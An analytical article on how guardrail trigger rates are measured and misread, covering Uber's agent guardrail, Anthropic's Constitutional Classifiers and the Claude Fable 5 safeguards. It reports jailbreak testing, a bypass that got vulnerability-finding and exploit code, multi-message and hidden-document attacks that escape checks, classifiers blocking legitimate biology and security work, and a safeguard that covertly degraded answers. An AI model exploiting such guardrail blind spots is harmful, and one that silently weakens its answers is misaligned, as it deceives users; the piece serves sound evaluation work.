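Uber tests each new version of the lists in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, alongside the active policy. Because both receive the same requests, any difference between their trigger rates must come from the policies. It can't come from fewer attacks or a different mix of users, two of the possible explanations that make an ordinary change in the rate hard to interpret.

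Shadow mode does not show which policy is better. If Uber ran the blocklist in shadow mode beside the refined allowlist, the blocklist's trigger rate would be 2.6 percentage points higher in the worked example, but Uber could not tell from the two rates that the blocklist was the weaker guardrail. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to the new policy until Uber enforces it, and its detection rate could fall when they do.

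Uber tests many other machine-learning systems the same way. Its 2025 engineering post *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that more than 75% of critical online uses have shadow tests. A new model then receives a small share of real traffic, and the platform automatically restores the old one if error rates, delays or processor load exceed set limits. These technical limits would not stop a guardrail that quickly and reliably approved the wrong requests. For the guardrail, Uber therefore also requires candidates to pass tests on labelled messages and has a person review every policy before it goes live.

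A stronger language model first labels live traffic, acting as a judge. It receives the interaction and a description of the agent's purpose, but not the guardrail's decision, so that decision cannot influence its answer. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, and review a sample of those where they agree.

Medical statisticians have long known that reviewing agreements is necessary, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, warns against estimating a test's error rates by re-examining only the patients on whom two tests disagree. In its guidance, the agency asks test makers to use a trustworthy reference to settle the disagreements and at least some of the agreements.

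Suppose Uber examines 10,000 interactions, of which 500 are out of bounds, and the guardrail misses 30 of the 500. The judge flags 20 of those misses but makes the same mistake as the guardrail on the other 10. Reviewers who look only at disagreements find 20 misses and 470 correct blocks, so they calculate a miss rate of 4.1% when the true rate is 6%.

The ten hidden misses are among about 9,400 interactions that both models allowed. If reviewers check 500 of these at random, they will more likely than not find no misses. If they find one, scaling up gives an estimate of about 19 hidden misses, nearly twice the true number. Checking a small sample of agreements therefore reduces the bias only on average, and any single estimate could be well off. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for evaluating medical tests, concluded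 that researchers still needed to establish whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when both checkers are language models working from the same description of the agent.

The judge's verdicts cannot replace the reviewers. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, found this with its own judges, which check its products' output for faults after the fact. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second judge re-examined 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them. The second judge could also be wrong, but when the team worked out the correct answers for flags on a set of test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were right. On another occasion, a supplier upgraded the model behind one judge, and the share of answers passing its accuracy check fell from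 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become worse.

MagicSchool then required repeated runs to agree before many of its judges could raise a flag, narrowed several definitions of failure, and chose a model for each judge separately. Flags on the same test cases fell 98%, from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The team could tell that the judges were finding more real failures only because it had established which flags were correct.

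### Production error rates

Uber reports that in production, across various agents, the guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and has a false-allow rate below 2%. The refined allowlist did worse on the benchmark, blocking 3.6% of legitimate messages and allowing 4.7% of those it should have blocked. The difference is plausible because Uber filled the benchmark with hard cases, while most real customers presumably ask for ordinary things. The live policies apparently contain both lists, and that combination blocked 8.2% of legitimate messages on the benchmark, another sign that benchmark rates do not transfer directly to production.

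The benchmark defines the false-allow rate as the share of out-of-bounds messages that the guardrail allows, and the production figure most likely means the same. If the 2% were instead a share of all requests, it would be a poor result. For example, if 5% of requests were out of bounds, the guardrail would be allowing 40% of them.

Uber does not state how many interactions its reviewers adjudicated. Even if they found no misses, they would need about 150 out-of-bounds interactions to be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 2%. Getting that many from a random sample would take about 3,000 interactions if 5% of traffic were out of bounds, or 30,000 if 0.5% were. One of MagicSchool's judges caught all 12 severe failures in its test set, but Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that, with so few cases, the judge's true detection rate for severe failures could still be as low as 73.5%.

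The production figures also depend on who used the service. In a separate experiment, Uber had several AI models attack the guardrail, each making more than one attempt. The guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model when that model had the exact list of permitted purposes, and at least 90% in the other conditions. The attacking models refused to cooperate in 17% to 71% of first attempts, so a more willing attacker might succeed more often. A service that drew many such attackers could have a miss rate well above 2% with the same guardrail.

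All of this requires people to read at least some customer messages. If privacy rules forbid that, the operator needs another way to estimate errors, such as a method Microsoft has tested.

### Actions and conversations outside the check

Uber's guardrail checks the request and the final reply, but not the steps in between. Suppose a manipulated banking agent sends money to the wrong account and then tells the customer that everything is in order. If the request looked normal, the exchange would probably pass both checks and be logged as two approvals. Uber's engineers say their results do not establish protection against unauthorised tool use or against instructions hidden in documents the agent reads.

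Other designs check the agent's actions. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) pause each proposed tool call before it runs and examine it alongside the agent's plan. They can approve the call, block it or return corrections so the agent can try again. Such a system needs its own way of counting triggers, because an agent that makes three faulty attempts at one harmless task could produce three.

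Uber's evaluation also does not cover attacks spread over several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations that break the rules as a whole even though each message passes a check on its own. Because no message triggers the guardrail, the trigger rate for such a conversation is zero whether it is counted by request or by session.

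Uber plans to extend the guardrail to whole conversations and to tool calls. Both changes would give it more chances to trigger, so Uber would have to report the new triggers separately to keep its figures comparable with earlier ones.

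## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: the trigger rate as a cost limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses guardrails to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It limits the trigger rate so that the guardrails inconvenience few ordinary users, and its engineers look for the classifier that stops the most attacks within that limit. It measures safety separately, by paying people to try to break the guardrails.

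### A budget for refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first system, which has two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other scores the model's answer after each new token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmless topics (such as high-school chemistry) and harmful ones (such as acquiring restricted chemicals).

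A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a test set while staying under three limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

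When the trigger rate is capped, a classifier that wrongly flags fewer harmless requests can also catch more attacks, because its threshold can be stricter. This is probably why robustness improved by more than 40% when the engineers added training examples of harmless topics.

An early prototype had no such limit on refusals and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic challenged testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

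The paper's abstract gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, but the figures come from different versions of the system. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, in about 3,700 hours of work. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

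Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns of the same trade-off. The classifiers in the product might be easier to break than those in the public test because they were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. In one trial from the report, engineers retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

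### Two-stage screening

Disguised requests had got past the older classifiers, both in Anthropic's own testing and in the government tests described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each request and its answer together. The new classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper check in front of it.

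The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange. Its triggers send suspicious exchanges to the stronger second stage, and the user gets a refusal only if that stage also flags the exchange. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage in the first two-stage version, and about 5.5% in the final version.

The final system refuses 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, the first stage triggers about 55,000 times and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of first-stage triggers end with the user getting an answer. An operator who logged every first-stage trigger as a block would overstate refusals by a factor of 110.

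Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one uses only some computing time. Missed attacks are more serious because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second stage confirms 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. For the first two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

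The final system's first stage is a probe that uses the main model's internal activity. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with the second classifier's, at nearly equal weight. This design adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. But it makes the guardrail depend on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shire and Kim's experiments with frozen probes suggest that Anthropic would have to recalibrate the probe whenever it updates that model.

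Anthropic rolled out its upgraded screening in early 2026 and set stricter filters for Claude Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In its summary of the 2026 paper, Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures measure different things.

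| | 0.38% (2025) | 0.05% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | Everything the classifiers would refuse |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Traffic | Random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai | One month of production traffic, in shadow mode |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

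An increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also excludes conversations that the classifiers flagged but the model would have refused anyway, so the classifiers may have triggered on more than 0.38% of conversations.

The change of unit could account for the whole drop. If conversations averaged 7.6 queries and every trigger fell in a different conversation, triggers on 0.05% of queries would affect 0.38% of conversations. The real effect is probably smaller, since someone who gets one refusal often tries again in the same conversation.

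Cunningham and colleagues also provide a fairer comparison. They rebuilt the older design, which uses separate classifiers for requests and answers, and it refused 0.073% of production queries. The newer design's rate of 0.050% is about a third lower. Even this comparison involves different models and periods, because the figure for the older design comes from its first week in production.

Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of production queries refused, which would include any real attempts to get help with a weapon. That makes it a trigger rate, *t*, so the false-alarm rate, *f*, may be lower.

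### What a low rate guarantees

Neither part of the trigger rate, the harm caught (*p*·*d*) or the false alarms ((1 − *p*)·*f*), can be negative, so neither can be larger than the total:

(1 − *p*)·*f* ≤ *t*, and therefore *f* ≤ *t* / (1 − *p*)

At a trigger rate of 0.05%, a guardrail can raise at most 500 false alarms per 1,000,000 queries, whatever the prevalence of harmful queries or the detection rate. If harmful queries are rare, the false-alarm rate is also at most about 0.05%. An operator can work out these limits without labelling any queries, and they may be all a company needs to judge whether its guardrail annoys too many customers.

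The share of traffic that is harmful and gets through is *p*·(1 − *d*). The trigger rate doesn't include this share, so a low trigger rate puts no upper limit on it. Each row below describes a service with 1,000,000 queries and 500 triggers.

| Harmful queries | Caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 490 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |

A guardrail that somebody has switched off has a trigger rate of zero, which satisfies any limit of this kind.

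The trigger rate does set a lower limit on misses, however. Since *p*·*d* cannot exceed *t*, missed harmful queries make up at least *p* − *t* of traffic. If an operator knew from another source that 2,000 of the 1,000,000 queries were harmful, 500 triggers would mean that at least 1,500 had got through. An operator can therefore use a low trigger rate to show that a guardrail is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. Even this is doubtful for weapons requests, because their prevalence is presumably well below the 0.05% trigger rate.

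The cap on false alarms also applies only to users as a whole. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Suppose a service received a million queries, 1,000 of them advanced chemistry questions, and its guardrail wrongly blocked 26% of those. That would be 260 questions, or only 0.026% of all traffic. The service could stay within a 0.05% limit while refusing about a quarter of its advanced chemistry questions.

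Anthropic deals with this partly by exempting users it has vetted. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Exemptions probably also lower the trigger rate, because the classifier no longer checks some of the people most likely to cause false alarms. A drop for that reason would not mean the classifier had improved.

### Two systems with the same refusal rate

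Cunningham and colleagues measured safety by the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries. They gave testers eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

Anthropic first compared the rebuilt older design with the exchange classifier, after setting both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Anthropic later tested the two-stage systems.

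| System | Production refusals, by query | Vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
| First two-stage system | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier's discovery rate is less than half that of the older design, but the counts are small. If the two were equally easy to break, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Testers also needed more time to break the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. The only attack to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

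The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the older design did, and this difference seems harder to dismiss. Some of the improvement may come from size rather than from reading the request and answer together.

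The evidence is somewhat stronger if we combine the three newer systems, which all judge answers in context. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the chance that 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities would be in the older design is less than 5%. This calculation assumes the discoveries were independent and ignores changes in questions and rewards between campaigns.

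Nobody could tell from the refusal rate on WildChat whether the exchange classifier is really twice as robust, because the engineers had set that rate to 0.1% for both systems. The refusal rates in production don't track robustness either. The older design refused the most queries and had the most vulnerabilities, but the final system refused more queries than the exchange classifier and had the lowest vulnerability discovery rate of all.

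Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At the older design's discovery rate, the testers' 198,000 queries would have produced three or four vulnerabilities. Finding only one is encouraging, but there would be about a 12% chance of that result even if the new system were no better.

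### Weaknesses of the discovery rate

The discovery rate depends on who does the testing. The table includes only results from the paid testing programme, in which nobody found an attack that made the first two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

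The discovery rate's denominator also depends on the trigger rate. Anthropic's testers get free access to the model, and some may use it for ordinary work. To exclude them, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. If the guardrail fired less often, fewer testers would exceed that threshold, which would shrink the denominator and make the discovery rate look worse. The filter could also exclude queries from a skilled tester who rarely set off the guardrail.

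*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses money instead of queries. It divides the total spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This average cost can be misleading if many of the jailbreaks are minor variants of one another. If testers spend $100,000 and find 100 versions of the same attack, the average is $1,000 per jailbreak, even though finding the first one may have taken most of the money. An attacker needs only one, so the study also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak. Variants can also distort counts of vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries.

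Both measures also require deciding whether an attack succeeded. There are usually too many answers for people to grade, so a language model does it. The grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 21 of the 85 answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that human reviewers had labelled as positive. In Anthropic's public test, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and most of the affected users ran it again.

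Red-teaming can still find failures that trigger counts would not show. During the two months of paid testing on the early prototype, one attack looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, and a dashboard would have recorded them as successfully blocked, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each trigger.

### Checks after release

Anthropic now runs a dedicated round of paid testing before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers, according to its February 2026 risk report. It also regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds, to check that all three block the same content. This comparison catches a broken or outdated guardrail on one service, but it wouldn't reveal a new kind of attack that gets past all three.

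Anthropic also tries to estimate how often a working universal jailbreak is available to the public. In May 2025, it expected one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak since the new classifiers launched. The estimate covers only jailbreaks Anthropic hears about. Those it found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

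At that point, Anthropic had given less priority to checking conversations after the fact because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. It has since introduced a method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The finding shows that a company with several working guardrails can still have misses that only a separate search reveals. It does not mean that weapons requests had passed the Constitutional Classifiers, because the method looks for many kinds of misuse.

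Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both missed does not lower them. The false-alarm rate was 1%, twenty times the share of queries that the final Constitutional Classifiers refused. Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms here because the assessment comes after the answer, so a mistaken flag doesn't block the reply.

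## Claude Fable 5: a trigger rate that moved with the rules

Anthropic held the trigger rate of its Constitutional Classifiers under a fixed limit, but it let the guardrails on Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, fire on many harmless requests so that the model could come out sooner. In several steps between August and November, it reduced how often they fired. Each reduction followed a change to the guardrails or the rules behind them, so the changes in Fable's trigger rate mostly reflect what the company decided to block.

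### The launch and the safety margin

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners and with fewer safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, when a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most biology and chemistry requests of any kind triggered a fallback.

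*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores cybersecurity requests from 0 to 100, and openly harmful ones score above 70. A threshold of 70 catches all of these, but an attacker could get past it by disguising a request to lower its score by 20 points. A threshold of 45 would still catch the disguised request, but it would also catch every harmless request that scores between 45 and 70. Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

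In July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories. It wants the classifiers to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing. In penetration testing, security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expects to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding a software flaw that other models can also find, but it still blocks a large fraction of them. It does not intend to block "benign" work, such as debugging, and attributes any such blocks to the safety margin.

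When Fable's classifier blocked a debugging question, it was doing roughly what its makers had set it up to do, which complicates the idea of a false alarm. A reviewer reading the trigger log would still mark the block as a mistake, and Anthropic calls such blocks false positives. The high trigger rate in June reflected the safety margin, and it would have been high even if nobody had attacked the model.

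Evidence about misses had to come from attack tests. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a short testing period. Another partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

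### Sessions, requests and users

The 5% at launch is a share of sessions, and a session can contain one request or hundreds. If each request triggers the guardrail independently with probability *q*, the chance that a session of *n* requests has at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.1% and 50 requests, this comes to 4.9%. The last column of the table gives the request rate that would produce a session rate of 5%.

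| Requests per session | Sessions with a trigger, if 0.1% of requests trigger | Request rate that gives 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.01% |

Anthropic's launch announcement gives no average session length, so "less than 5%" could correspond to any of the rates in the last column. This also makes it hard to compare Fable with the final version of the Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 0.05% of queries. Fable's 5% limit is a hundred times higher, but it applies to sessions rather than individual requests. In sessions of 50 requests, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect 2.5% of sessions, half of Fable's limit.

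Per-session and per-query rates are easy to confuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the model's safety documentation, describes the safeguards as firing about 5% of the time on a user's natural set of queries. If 5% of individual queries triggered a fallback, 92% of 50-query sessions would have at least one.

Real triggers are not independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will often ask ten. If each affected session of 50 requests had 20 triggers, 5% of sessions would correspond to 2% of requests. The long automated runs that Fable was built for instead widen the gap between the session and request rates, because a coding agent that makes 500 requests has many chances to trigger the guardrail, and a single trigger counts the whole run as affected.

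The 5% is a share of sessions, and the share of users who encounter a fallback can be higher. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one that month. CSO, a magazine for security managers, took the 5% to mean that most users would effectively get the full model in ordinary use, which is a fair description of most of their time.

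### A bypass in June and a stricter classifier in July

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

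The bypass would not have shown up in the trigger rate, and it worked even though Anthropic had made the guardrails unusually strict.

Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the comparison.

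If Anthropic is right that bypassing a guardrail with a wide margin isn't always harmful, then counting all bypasses equally has much the same defect as counting triggers. To try to address this, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

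Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Companies seldom publish detection rates like this one, but it covers only one technique, which the engineers already knew and had trained the classifier against. It doesn't measure the share of all attacks that Fable stops.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The trigger rate for cybersecurity therefore presumably rose in July, whether or not attacks increased.

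### The moved boundary in biology

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85% in testing.

Most of that drop came from a change in what the classifier was supposed to catch. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Over the summer, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Fable could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback.

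Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the classifier's boundary moving through the band of harmless requests towards the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The 85% figure combines these two effects, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed. Either could change the trigger rate even if users' requests stayed the same.

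The 85% figure barely depends on how many harmful requests the classifier misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose Fable receives 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the launch classifier reroutes 95,000, including all the harmful ones. If a new classifier cuts fallbacks by 85% and still catches every harmful request, 14,250 fallbacks remain. If it misses 40 of the harmful requests and everything else stays the same, 14,210 remain, a cut of 85.04%. Both cuts round to 85%, even though the classifier lets through 40% of the harmful requests in the second case.

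Anthropic checked whether the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. It published no miss rate with the update, and "generally" could cover a wide range. Serious harm seems unlikely from the newly allowed topics, so the change was probably a good trade. It remains unclear whether the classifier became easier to fool near its new boundary. The wide margin had existed partly to guard against attempts to fool it.

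The reduction also applies only to biology fallbacks, so its effect on a product depends on what share of that product's fallbacks biology causes. If biology caused 80% of all fallbacks in a chat app, an 85% cut would reduce the app's total by 68%. If it caused 10% of fallbacks in a programming tool, the total would fall by only 8.5%.

The model that handled flagged biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful than Fable to someone developing a weapon. But a fallback is only as safe as the model that answers, and a count of fallbacks doesn't record which model that was.

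### Fewer cybersecurity triggers in September and November

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Earlier in the announcement, it described the change as blocking 60% fewer false positives.

Those are different quantities, because part of the reduction came from a new permission. Anthropic now let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. In July, it had still wanted to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, so the classifier was correct to stop them. Under the September rules, the same block would apparently be a false alarm. Some of the 60% may therefore be triggers that Anthropic reclassified, and the rest triggers that the classifier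 learned to avoid.

"Per session" also means something different here than it did in June. The launch figure was the share of sessions with any fallback, while this one is the average number of interventions per session. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 100 interventions, five in each of 20 sessions. After a 60% cut, the remaining 40 could be spread over the same 20 sessions, two in each, and the share of affected sessions would stay at 2%. They could also be concentrated in eight sessions, five in each, and the share would fall to 0.8%.

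Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) added to the confusion by listing 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions next to the 60% for cybersecurity. The 85% was the August reduction, which Anthropic had restated for the new release. A reader who took it for a second 85% cut would conclude that 98% of the original biology fallbacks had gone. Anthropic had also narrowed its description of the figure, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September.

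Anthropic reported more on robustness this time. It commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity safeguards and the security company Gray Swan to run automated attacks, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so less serious jailbreaks may well have been found.

The latest change came with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing across Anthropic's chat service, Claude Code and Cowork, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

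These three percentages contain a little information about the mix of triggers. If all blocks were in one of the two fields, and cybersecurity made up a share *x* of them under Fable 5.1, then

60*x* + 40(1 − *x*) = 55

and *x* is 75%. The estimate is loose. If Anthropic rounded each figure to the nearest five points, *x* could be anything from half upwards. It does fit the history, since the August update had already removed most of the biology triggers.

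Multiplying the reported reductions gives a rough picture of the whole period.

| After the change in | Biology triggers (June launch = 100) | Cybersecurity triggers (July = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| July | 100 | 100 |
| August | 15 | 100 |
| September | 15 | 40 |
| November | 9 | 16 |

The table compares figures from different products and in different units, so it shows orders of magnitude at best. The cybersecurity column also starts from July, after Anthropic had made the classifier stricter. If that change had raised triggers by 50%, the November level would be 24% of the June level, and part of the later drop would only have reversed the increase.

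Anthropic says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That could well be true, but the 55% drop is not evidence for it.

### Complaints from specialists

Users complained within hours of the launch, and those in biology and security had the most to complain about. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable had rerouted routine defensive work such as incident response and basic forensics. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported setting off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Understanding AI cited the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

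Such cases are compatible with the 5% that Anthropic had announced, although IlSoftware.it presents them as a sign that practice differed from that figure. If 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them led to a fallback, while 1% of all other sessions did, the overall rate would be 4.96%, even though a biologist would trigger the guardrail in every working session.

Some observers suspected that the classifiers used a user's earlier conversations and profile as well as the current request. Anthropic had not given full technical details, so this was a guess. If it were true, triggers would be even more concentrated among particular users, and a specialist could not avoid them by rewording a question.

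Anthropic had predicted the frustration in its launch announcement, and it told Axios in June that it was being conservative at first and working to improve the safeguards over time. But Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. If the users who leave are the ones the guardrail interrupts most, their departure would also lower the trigger rate.

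Mowshowitz defended the decision. Opus 4.8 was still available to anyone who disliked Fable, and in his view the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. He thought Anthropic should work to lower the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, but understood why it had prioritized avoiding misses. His argument holds for a programmer who sees an occasional fallback, but it is weaker for a virologist, who was already getting Opus for nearly everything and had to read a notice each time.

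Outsiders can measure false alarms because they need only harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a tester writing as seconds0, tested how often Fable's classifier blocked a sample of MMLU exam questions from different subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a control. The report opens with a warning that its results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Anthropic did this in August, when it changed the rules for biology but kept the name "Claude Fable 5."

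### The safeguard users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people who wanted help building advanced AI models. It covered work such as designing systems to train a model across many machines, developing specialised chips and planning the first stage of a language model's training. IlSoftware.it describes this safeguard as silently making the answers worse. Fable did not notify the user or openly switch to another model.

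Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether they were seeing the model's real ability. One critic quoted by Understanding AI called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". In response, Anthropic announced the day after the launch that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others, with a visible notice. On June 11 it noted the revision in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests.

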